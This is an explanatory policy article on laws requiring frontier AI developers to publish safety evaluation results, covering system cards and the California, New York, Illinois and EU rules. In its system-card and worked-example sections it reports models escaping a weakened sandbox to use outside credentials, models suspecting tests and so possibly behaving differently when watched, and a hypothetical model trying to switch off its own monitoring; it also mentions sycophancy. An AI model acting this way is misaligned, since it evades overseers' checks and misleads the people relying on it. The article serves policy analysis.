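# Mandatory publication of frontier AI safety evaluation results

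## Safety evaluations and what publishing them means

Mandatory publication of frontier AI safety evaluation results is the proposal that the law should require developers of the most capable AI models to publish what they find when they test those models for danger. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time; several laws set the threshold by training computation, for example more than 10^26 operations. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do it, or whether its safeguards hold. Much of this testing happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and the companies hold most of the results. They usually release results in a system card, the industry's name for the evaluation report issued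 with a new model. Companies began writing these cards voluntarily, and California's SB 53 and a handful of other laws now prescribe part of what developers must publish.

### One test, step by step

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test for whether the model might speed up AI research, which could let AI abilities grow faster than precautions, as well as tests for other threats. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists automated AI research among the most common threats in companies' safety frameworks, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a test result crosses a threshold.

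Nobody can test for runaway research directly, so testers choose tasks that stand in for it. OpenAI chose debugging because faulty experiments waste computing power and researchers' time, and finding the fault mostly means searching through large amounts of material. The company therefore expects progress in debugging to be an early sign of progress in research. Its test uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. The test also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or a badly built training environment without any hint of what to look for.

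Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks it compared included an intention to elicit full capabilities. Even thorough elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, try to break into a simulated company network, and the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The institute still stressed that its results show the minimum of what the model can do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

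GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to 32 of 41 bugs. Two decimal places overstate the precision possible with so few tasks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of government testing bodies, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, 83 correct answers out of 100 imply a range of 74% to 89% on similar questions. The same calculation for 32 out of 41 gives roughly 63% to 88%.

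OpenAI then compares the score with the two thresholds in its framework, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI judged Astra's score of 78.05% to be below its "indicative" threshold for High, so Astra's research ability triggered no extra precautions. Its hacking ability did trigger them, because OpenAI rated it Critical. As the company had announced before the launch, it at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. The blogger thezvi recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that by November 2026 OpenAI had judged that GPT-6.2 Astra did reach High for self-improvement, making it the first model the company released at that level.

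The least visible step is often how a developer turns a score into a decision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had expert teams write reports on two scenarios with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders have not yet given any such report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the conclusion but objected that readers could not tell what higher score would have reversed it.

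### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Testing whether a model tends to do harm unasked requires a different design from tests of ability such as debugging and network intrusion. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model that behaved well only because it suspected a test would produce the same low figure, and Mythos 5.2 and its sister version voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to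 predict.

Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model work. For Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe biology requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for answering harmless biology questions without needless refusal fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Readers need both sets of scores because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on the first measure alone.

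Any of these tests can be run on a model without its safeguards (a pre-mitigation evaluation) or with them (a post-mitigation evaluation). In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies must report both, because good behaviour with safeguards on may conceal a dangerous model that one jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) would expose. In their comparison of models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered 70% to 75% of the questions in a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers turned those questions into requests that a would-be weapon maker might type, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. Readers given only one of these results could not have seen that the two models had similar knowledge but very different safeguards. The exercise was a demonstration, because the researchers had no access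 to versions without safeguards and they call their risk thresholds arbitrary.

### How much a company can publish

"Publishing the results" can mean anything from one sentence saying that a test took place to a complete record. On outside testing of Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security reports only that the UK institute, METR and a firm named Frontier Design tested the model before release. Readers learn that outsiders had access, but not what they found.

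A developer can go further and publish a verdict. Meta wrote that it had detected no meaningful uplift for malicious actors from its Llama 3.1 model, a statement that Bowen and colleagues call vague. Some verdicts come with reasons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains its finding that the model cannot help create novel weapons by pointing to weaknesses that persist from an earlier model.

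Summaries with scores let readers compare models. Irregular, a third-party evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests the model or checks the developer's tests), gave Astra 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, and neither solved any of the seven hardest. But summaries can leave out caveats. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short public version of the Astra card, reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. It omits the warning, included in the revised full card, that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show.

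Publishing the method discloses more than publishing scores alone. The AAIMES Network proposes that evaluators state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, how they measured, which version of the model they used and with what settings, the uncertainties, and any conflict of interest. The fullest publication would also include the tasks themselves and the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model did. The network advises restraint in publishing this material. Questions about weapons can give useful information to the people the tests are meant to guard against, attackers can use a list of successful jailbreaks, and published test questions end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. Evaluators can instead describe how they built a set of questions and provide harmless invented examples.

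A single card can combine several of these levels. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours, but it withholds the product's name, the configuration and the mechanics because the flaws may still be unpatched. The card's chapter on safeguards publicly summarizes a longer internal report. A statute that only required companies to publish their results would leave all these choices to them.

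### Testing, telling a government and telling the public

Debates about publication often conflate a duty to test, a duty to tell a government and a duty to tell the public. A law can impose any of them without the others. A duty to test does not stop a company from keeping the results private, and a company that must publish its results but need not test can comply by stating that it has none. Governments can also learn things that the public does not. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with official testing bodies in the United States and Britain, although no rule required it.

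The last two duties can overlap, since a government body may publish what it learns, as the UK institute did with its intrusion test. Under the AAIMES Network's proposal, the public would get enough detail to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments would get sensitive material under controls, and developers would get the full account of the weaknesses they have to fix.

### Inside a system card

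Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos is for vetted users and has lighter restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The card opens with a four-page summary and a short introduction, then covers seven areas of testing.

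| Part | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 14–44 | Tests required by Anthropic's safety framework: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risk from misaligned behaviour |
| Cyber | 45–58 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the cyber safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful and harmless requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, elections |
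| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of the model as an autonomous agent; hidden malicious instructions in web pages and files |
| Alignment | 90–138 | Monitoring of internal use, automated audits, honesty, ability to evade oversight |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | The model's apparent preferences and attitude to its circumstances |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | Performance in coding, mathematics, science and office work |

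In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It calls one result on harmful manipulation inconclusive. A version of the model trained without refusals scored in the range of a threshold, but the test appears too easy and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers contributed some findings, including a case where the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it.

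About 40 of these pages cover capabilities, and they serve customers comparing products at least as much as readers worried about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) presents dangerous abilities differently, separating the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model had reached a threshold from those it ran only for information. This makes it easier to see how the evidence led to the verdict. Cards also change after release. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates within four weeks of publishing it, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

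### From voluntary promises to disputes

Publication began with voluntary commitments that carried no penalties. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on the abilities and limits of significant new ones. That September, companies also began to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

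The weakness of voluntary promises showed in 2025, when companies released models before publishing safety reports, or without publishing them. In February, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, with a "medium" risk rating and a promise of a system card, which followed about three weeks later. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, telling TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Hersey reported that by September, civil society groups were worried that the way Google DeepMind released new models did not meet its commitments. Google's reply depended on the definition of a release and OpenAI's on the definition of a frontier model, and under a voluntary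 promise each company sets those definitions itself.

People disagree about whether a legal requirement should replace voluntary promises to publish. Some argue that evaluation results are a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone. They expect companies to publish too little unless the law compels them. Others argue that citizens need diverse and balanced information about AI, which they cannot get while developers choose what to reveal. More cautious people would send results only to governments and vetted experts, because detailed findings can be an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. Defenders of voluntary practice would leave publication to the companies, citing trade secrets and objections to compelled speech. The most demanding critics think a duty to publish is too weak and want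 binding obligations on what a company does with a dangerous model, whatever it discloses.

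## What the law requires developers to publish

Since the disputes of 2025, legislators have written their own definitions of a frontier model and of its release. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act already applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against them since 2 August 2026. The three state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their evaluation results. EU law calls for a much longer report, which the provider sends to a regulator and mostly does not have to publish.

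### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in California on 29 September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Newsom asked a group of experts to work out a different policy, and they published their final report in June 2025. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations, using transparency to hold developers to account.

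AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in *California SB 53* (2025). The law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Nearly everything SB 53 requires about test results applies to these large developers.

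Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items is a test result, so a developer below the revenue threshold could release a frontier model with a lawful report that does not mention danger, as long as it makes no false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk elsewhere.

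A large developer has to add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model

A developer may put all of the required information in a system card, so companies that already issued detailed cards did not need a new kind of document.

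"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Under this definition, tests of how much a model helps a human hacker who stays in charge seem to fall outside the duty, although they fill many pages of current system cards. The chapters on child safety, political bias and model welfare in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also seem to fall outside it.

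SB 53 also doesn't prescribe any particular test. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The duty to test therefore comes from the company's own framework, and the law holds the company only to the procedure described there, however loose. For example, skipping a biological weapons test breaks the law if the framework promises one before each release. The statute doesn't define "summary" either, so OpenAI's score of 78.05% on 41 debugging tasks and a single sentence stating that Astra fell below the High threshold could both plausibly count as summaries.

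The law's definitions would have settled part of the 2025 disputes. To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could no longer rely on the label "experimental" alone, though it might still argue that evaluation was the main purpose. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would depend on the number of computing operations used to train it, which the company knows and outsiders can only estimate. Every year from 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to these definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A "substantially modified" version of an existing model needs a new report, but each large developer decides which modifications are substantial and explains in its own framework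 how it does so.

### What goes to California in confidence

A company can use a powerful model for months before anyone outside sees it, for instance to speed up its own research. Under SB 53, this internal use does not trigger a transparency report, but a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it. The developer sends these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the office. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

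Frontier developers of every size must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Deception during such a test is therefore an evaluation result that need not be reported as an incident. The public will learn about incidents only through an anonymised, aggregated report that the office must produce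 each year from 1 January 2027.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and a statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under the act if they fail to publish a required transparency report.

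### "Trust but verify"

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, trace the reasoning behind SB 53 to the California experts' report of 2025. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that does not work, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the state gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can draw on what emerges when writing later laws.

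California's legislators also gave a more practical reason in the statute's preamble. They found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The act makes reporting mandatory but does much less to standardize it. It sets no template, required measurements or minimum level of detail, so two companies with equally dangerous models could lawfully publish summaries that nobody can compare.

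SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement. Employees responsible for managing critical risks can report a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, and the act bars their employer from retaliating. But nothing in the act lets the Office of Emergency Services demand the data behind a summary or test a model itself, so discovering a misleading summary may well depend on an employee reporting it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Some of those involved now have a stake in the outcome. The report discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, who sat on its advisory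 group, has joined OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December after negotiating amendments. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire original and follows SB 53 almost word for word. It sets the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, requires the same contents in the transparency report, and requires large developers to add the same four summaries. All these duties start on 1 January 2027 and apply to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

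The laws differ mainly in what the state can do with the information. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only its approach. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A large developer must send quarterly summaries on internal use to an office within the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

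New York's office can also write rules. The act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could in principle ask for confidence intervals or sample sizes, which the act does not require. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over transparency reports.

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by November 2026 the department had opened an online portal and told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, its guidance had set quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, and the Attorney General had announced an AI enforcement unit. To register, a company files a disclosure statement that covers its ownership, addresses and contacts, but no test results. A company that operates without filing this statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New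 York RAISE Act* reports that the governor also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks. The act gives the centre no right of access to unreleased models, but if it gets access, New York will be able to check on developers in a way that SB 53 does not provide for.

The office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other public bodies, and the shared documents remain exempt from public records requests. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to send them securely to other states.

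### Illinois's SB 315

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, making it the third state law of this kind. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that he did so despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state regulation of AI developers. The act adopts California's thresholds and transparency report contents, and adds a requirement that large developers provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect the summaries automatically, but the format would not make vague findings more specific.

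Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. That agency also receives the quarterly summaries on internal use. The penalties match New York's.

Published accounts disagree about when these duties start. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. In Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm wrote that the registration and whistleblower provisions apply from January 2027 and the framework and audit duties from January 2028, without giving a date for transparency reports in its outline. The statute gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the whole act and names a later date for only two duties:

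| Duty in Illinois | Start |
|---|---|
| Transparency report, with summaries from large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Quarterly summaries on internal use | 1 January 2027 |
| Critical incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure statement (registration) | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |

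Under this timetable, from 2027 Illinois requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their safety framework, a year before it requires them to have a framework. On a strict reading, a developer without one might have nothing to summarise. In practice, any company large enough to be covered will have published a framework for California, and that document fits the Illinois definition (documented protocols to manage catastrophic risk). The first Illinois summaries should therefore contain results from January 2027, although a company could dispute this until a court or the agency settles it.

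Lawyers also disagree about whether the three state laws amount to one rule. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, while Skadden describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the publication requirements better, because a single system card with a machine-readable annex could satisfy all three states. The patchwork is in developers' dealings with government, which involve three agencies, two deadlines for reporting incidents, two separate registrations and an audit in only one state.

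### The European Union

The AI Act covers models trained with fewer operations than the American laws require, and it has no revenue threshold. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), any company that has used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, to train a model it deploys in the EU must meet the act's safety requirements unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Whatever the company has promised in its own framework, Article 55 requires it to evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks (the act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models), to protect the model against theft, and to report serious incidents.

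The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter covers these risks. Signing is voluntary. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the act. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company explain how its measures compare with the code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

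The chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's inconclusive test of manipulation in Mythos 5.1 and tests of how well a model helps a human hacker therefore concern risks that the European rules name and the three state laws do not. Signatories also accept standards for how the tests are run. Their evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and time. The recommended minimum is 20 business days with the model before release. Evaluators may also need access to the model's internal reasoning and to versions with few safeguards. Signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

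The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the code requires a signatory to prepare before placing a model on the European market. In the report, the company describes the model and how it behaves, the risks it identified, how it tested for them and what it did to reduce them, and justifies its decision to go ahead. It must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. thezvi found no such conditions in Anthropic's weapons assessment. The signatory also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves.

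The AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market, and it also receives the company's safety framework. The public is entitled to much less. Under the code, a signatory must publish summarised versions of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory makes the initial decision about what is necessary, and it may leave out sensitive material. The act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but this summary concerns copyright and data rather than safety. If European readers find detailed test results in a system card, the company probably published them by its own practice or because of the American statutes.

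Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Until August 2026 the Commission could do little if a provider ignored these duties. It can now demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to test models gives the Commission a means of verification that California lacks, but the Commission needs staff who can use it.

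### Other countries

No other country appears to have a general duty to publish frontier safety results. South Korea comes closest. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks and to submit the results to the science ministry, but not to publish them. China requires providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to share.

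### The four laws side by side

| Law | Who reports results | To whom | What results | In what detail | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Catastrophic-risk assessments under the company's own framework | Summaries, in no set format | At or before deployment; every three months for internal use. In force since January 2026 |
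| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use | The same | Summaries; the office may add requirements | The same, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The public; the state emergency management agency for internal use | The same | Machine-readable summaries for the public | The same, from 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers above 10^25 operations, unless the AI Office waives the duty | The AI Office; the public where necessary to address systemic risk | Evaluations of weapons, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks | Full Model Report with sample outputs; a summary if published | By the time the model goes on the EU market. Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

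The three American rows describe large developers. The EU row describes signatories of the code, since other providers may choose another way to comply.

### One release in January 2027

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has used it internally since October 2026. The company has signed the European code. On 20 January 2027, it releases the model in the United States and the EU. Before the release, the company's testers found that the model gave novices noticeable help with one step in making a biological weapon, but not enough to reach the threshold in the company's framework. In a separate test of internal use, the model twice tried to switch off its own monitoring. This information would then be shared as follows.

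- The public can already read the company's safety framework. By 20 January it can also read the transparency report, probably as part of a system card, with summaries of the biology assessment and its result, of any outside evaluators' involvement, and of the other steps taken under the framework. Illinois requires a machine-readable version of the summaries. The company may mention that the model fell below the threshold without giving the score.
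- California's Office of Emergency Services receives the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, which should cover the attempts to switch off monitoring if the company's assessment did. The office has no right to a fuller account of the biology test.
- New York's office receives the same kind of quarterly summary, and the company must have registered by 1 January.
- The Illinois agency receives its own quarterly summary and a disclosure statement. The first audit is still a year away.
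- The AI Office receives the full Model Report, with the method and results of the biology evaluation, sample outputs, any reports from outside evaluators and the reasons for going ahead. The public sees a European summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

If the model's attempts to undermine its monitoring happened during ordinary work rather than in a test, and involved deception that materially raised catastrophic risk, they would also count as a critical safety incident. The developer would then have to report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

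The three state agencies therefore learn roughly what the public learns about the biology result, because the statutes require the company to publish a summary on its website but not to send the states a longer version. Only the AI Office learns more about that result. The confidential summaries that the states receive cover the model's use inside the company. If the company had kept the model for its own use and never released it, no American law would have required it to publish a transparency report, but the states would still have received their confidential summaries every three months.

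## The argument from information as a public good

Under the American laws, a company can arguably meet its duty to publish with one sentence saying that its model fell below a threshold. One argument for requiring more is that test results are a public good. A hospital's security team and a rival developer can both act on GPT-6 Astra's hacking scores without leaving less information for anyone else. Economists call such a good non-rivalrous. It is also non-excludable if, like clean air, it is open to everyone.

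### From shared use to a legal duty

The argument has four steps:

1. Once a test result exists, everyone can use it at no extra cost, so secrecy wastes part of its value.
2. The company that runs the test captures only some of that value, because rivals, officials and the public benefit without paying.
3. The company compares the cost of the test with its own share of the benefit, so it runs too few tests and shares too few results.
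4. The state may correct this by requiring companies to test and publish, or by paying for it.

Suppose a test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon costs $10 million. The result is worth $6 million to the developer, which can use it to improve its safeguards. It is worth $8 million to rivals, who learn what to look for in their own models, and $12 million to the public, because health agencies can prepare. The total benefit is $26 million, but a developer that paid the full cost would lose $4 million, so it has no financial reason to run the test.

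Suppose the developer runs the test anyway, because its staff insist, and the result is bad. Publishing it would cost the developer $3 million in sales and bring everyone else $20 million in benefits. None of that $20 million reaches the developer, so it keeps the result to itself.

Companies in other industries have kept knowledge of safety problems to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post about secrecy in AI companies, recounts that General Motors knew a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine of a moving car and disable the airbags. The company recalled about 2.5 million vehicles ten years later and paid compensation for 124 deaths.

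The public's $12 million benefit is the least certain number in the example. Transformer's opinion piece *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives examples of what it might include. Outside experts can find mistakes in a company's tests, and biosecurity specialists and officials can build defences before a dangerous ability spreads. The piece suggests that outsiders might have caught the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a problem OpenAI's own tests missed. Nobody can reliably put a dollar value on such benefits, so a government that relied on the argument would have to guess.

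### Who makes this case for AI

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the theory to AI safety as a whole in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that markets may provide too little safety because everyone benefits from it, while the company that invests in it bears the cost. Each company or country can then invest less and rely on the efforts of others, which economists call free riding.

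Several international statements use the term "public good" for different things. The Manhattan Declaration, which Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson and others put forward in September 2024, applies it to scientific understanding of AI's abilities and risks. Test results fit most naturally under this definition. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, issued the same month, applies the term to safety protocols and verification methods. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI adds institutions and the infrastructure that countries need to develop AI.

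A government could endorse all of these statements without accepting that a company must publish a particular score. Blomquist and colleagues do not advocate a specific policy, and they warn that safety knowledge is often hard to separate from knowledge of how to build more capable models, which gives states a reason to withhold some of it.

The forum post comes closer to a legal proposal, because it discusses a legal duty to publish safety research and tax breaks for companies that do so. It calls withholding important safety research for commercial reasons "safety hoarding". It suggests that a company may do this to be known as the only safe developer, to have a head start when regulation tightens, or to avoid drawing attention to a problem it can't solve.

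The post acknowledges that its evidence about AI companies is thin. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks, while Steven Adler, a former employee, described pushback on several projects. The post also quotes interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues with staff in the self-driving car industry, who saw safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage. Those interviews show that companies can treat safety knowledge as property even when lives depend on it, but not how often AI developers do so.

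### Secrecy, subsidy and compulsion

A secret test result is not a public good in the strict sense, because the company can exclude everyone else from it. Blomquist and colleagues classify goods that are non-rivalrous but excludable, such as paywalled academic journals, as club goods. They reply that companies can restrict safety knowledge only for a time, since good techniques eventually spread through the field. This argument is more convincing for methods than for results, which may be out of date by the time they emerge. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months.

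Compulsory publication complicates the argument because it would itself make the results non-excludable. If rivals can read every result for free, each company has more reason to wait for others to pay for the tests. The risk is greatest with methods that competitors can copy. A score for one model is much less useful to a rival, so a duty to publish only scores should give companies less reason to wait than a duty to publish everything.

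A subsidy would also solve the problem in the worked example. The government could pay the developer $4 million to run the test and another $3 million to publish a bad result. Everyone else would gain $20 million at a cost of at most $7 million, and nobody would be forced to do anything. The public-good argument by itself therefore supports subsidy as much as compulsion, so choosing compulsion requires further premises.

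One such premise is that the model endangers people who neither built it nor bought it. In that case, it seems the developer should pay for testing, as a chemical plant pays to measure its emissions. Under the subsidy, the developer would collect the extra $3 million only if its model turned out to be dangerous, so the subsidy would reward it for having built a dangerous model. The $3 million in lost sales is also not entirely a loss to society, because some customers will spend their money on a safer model instead.

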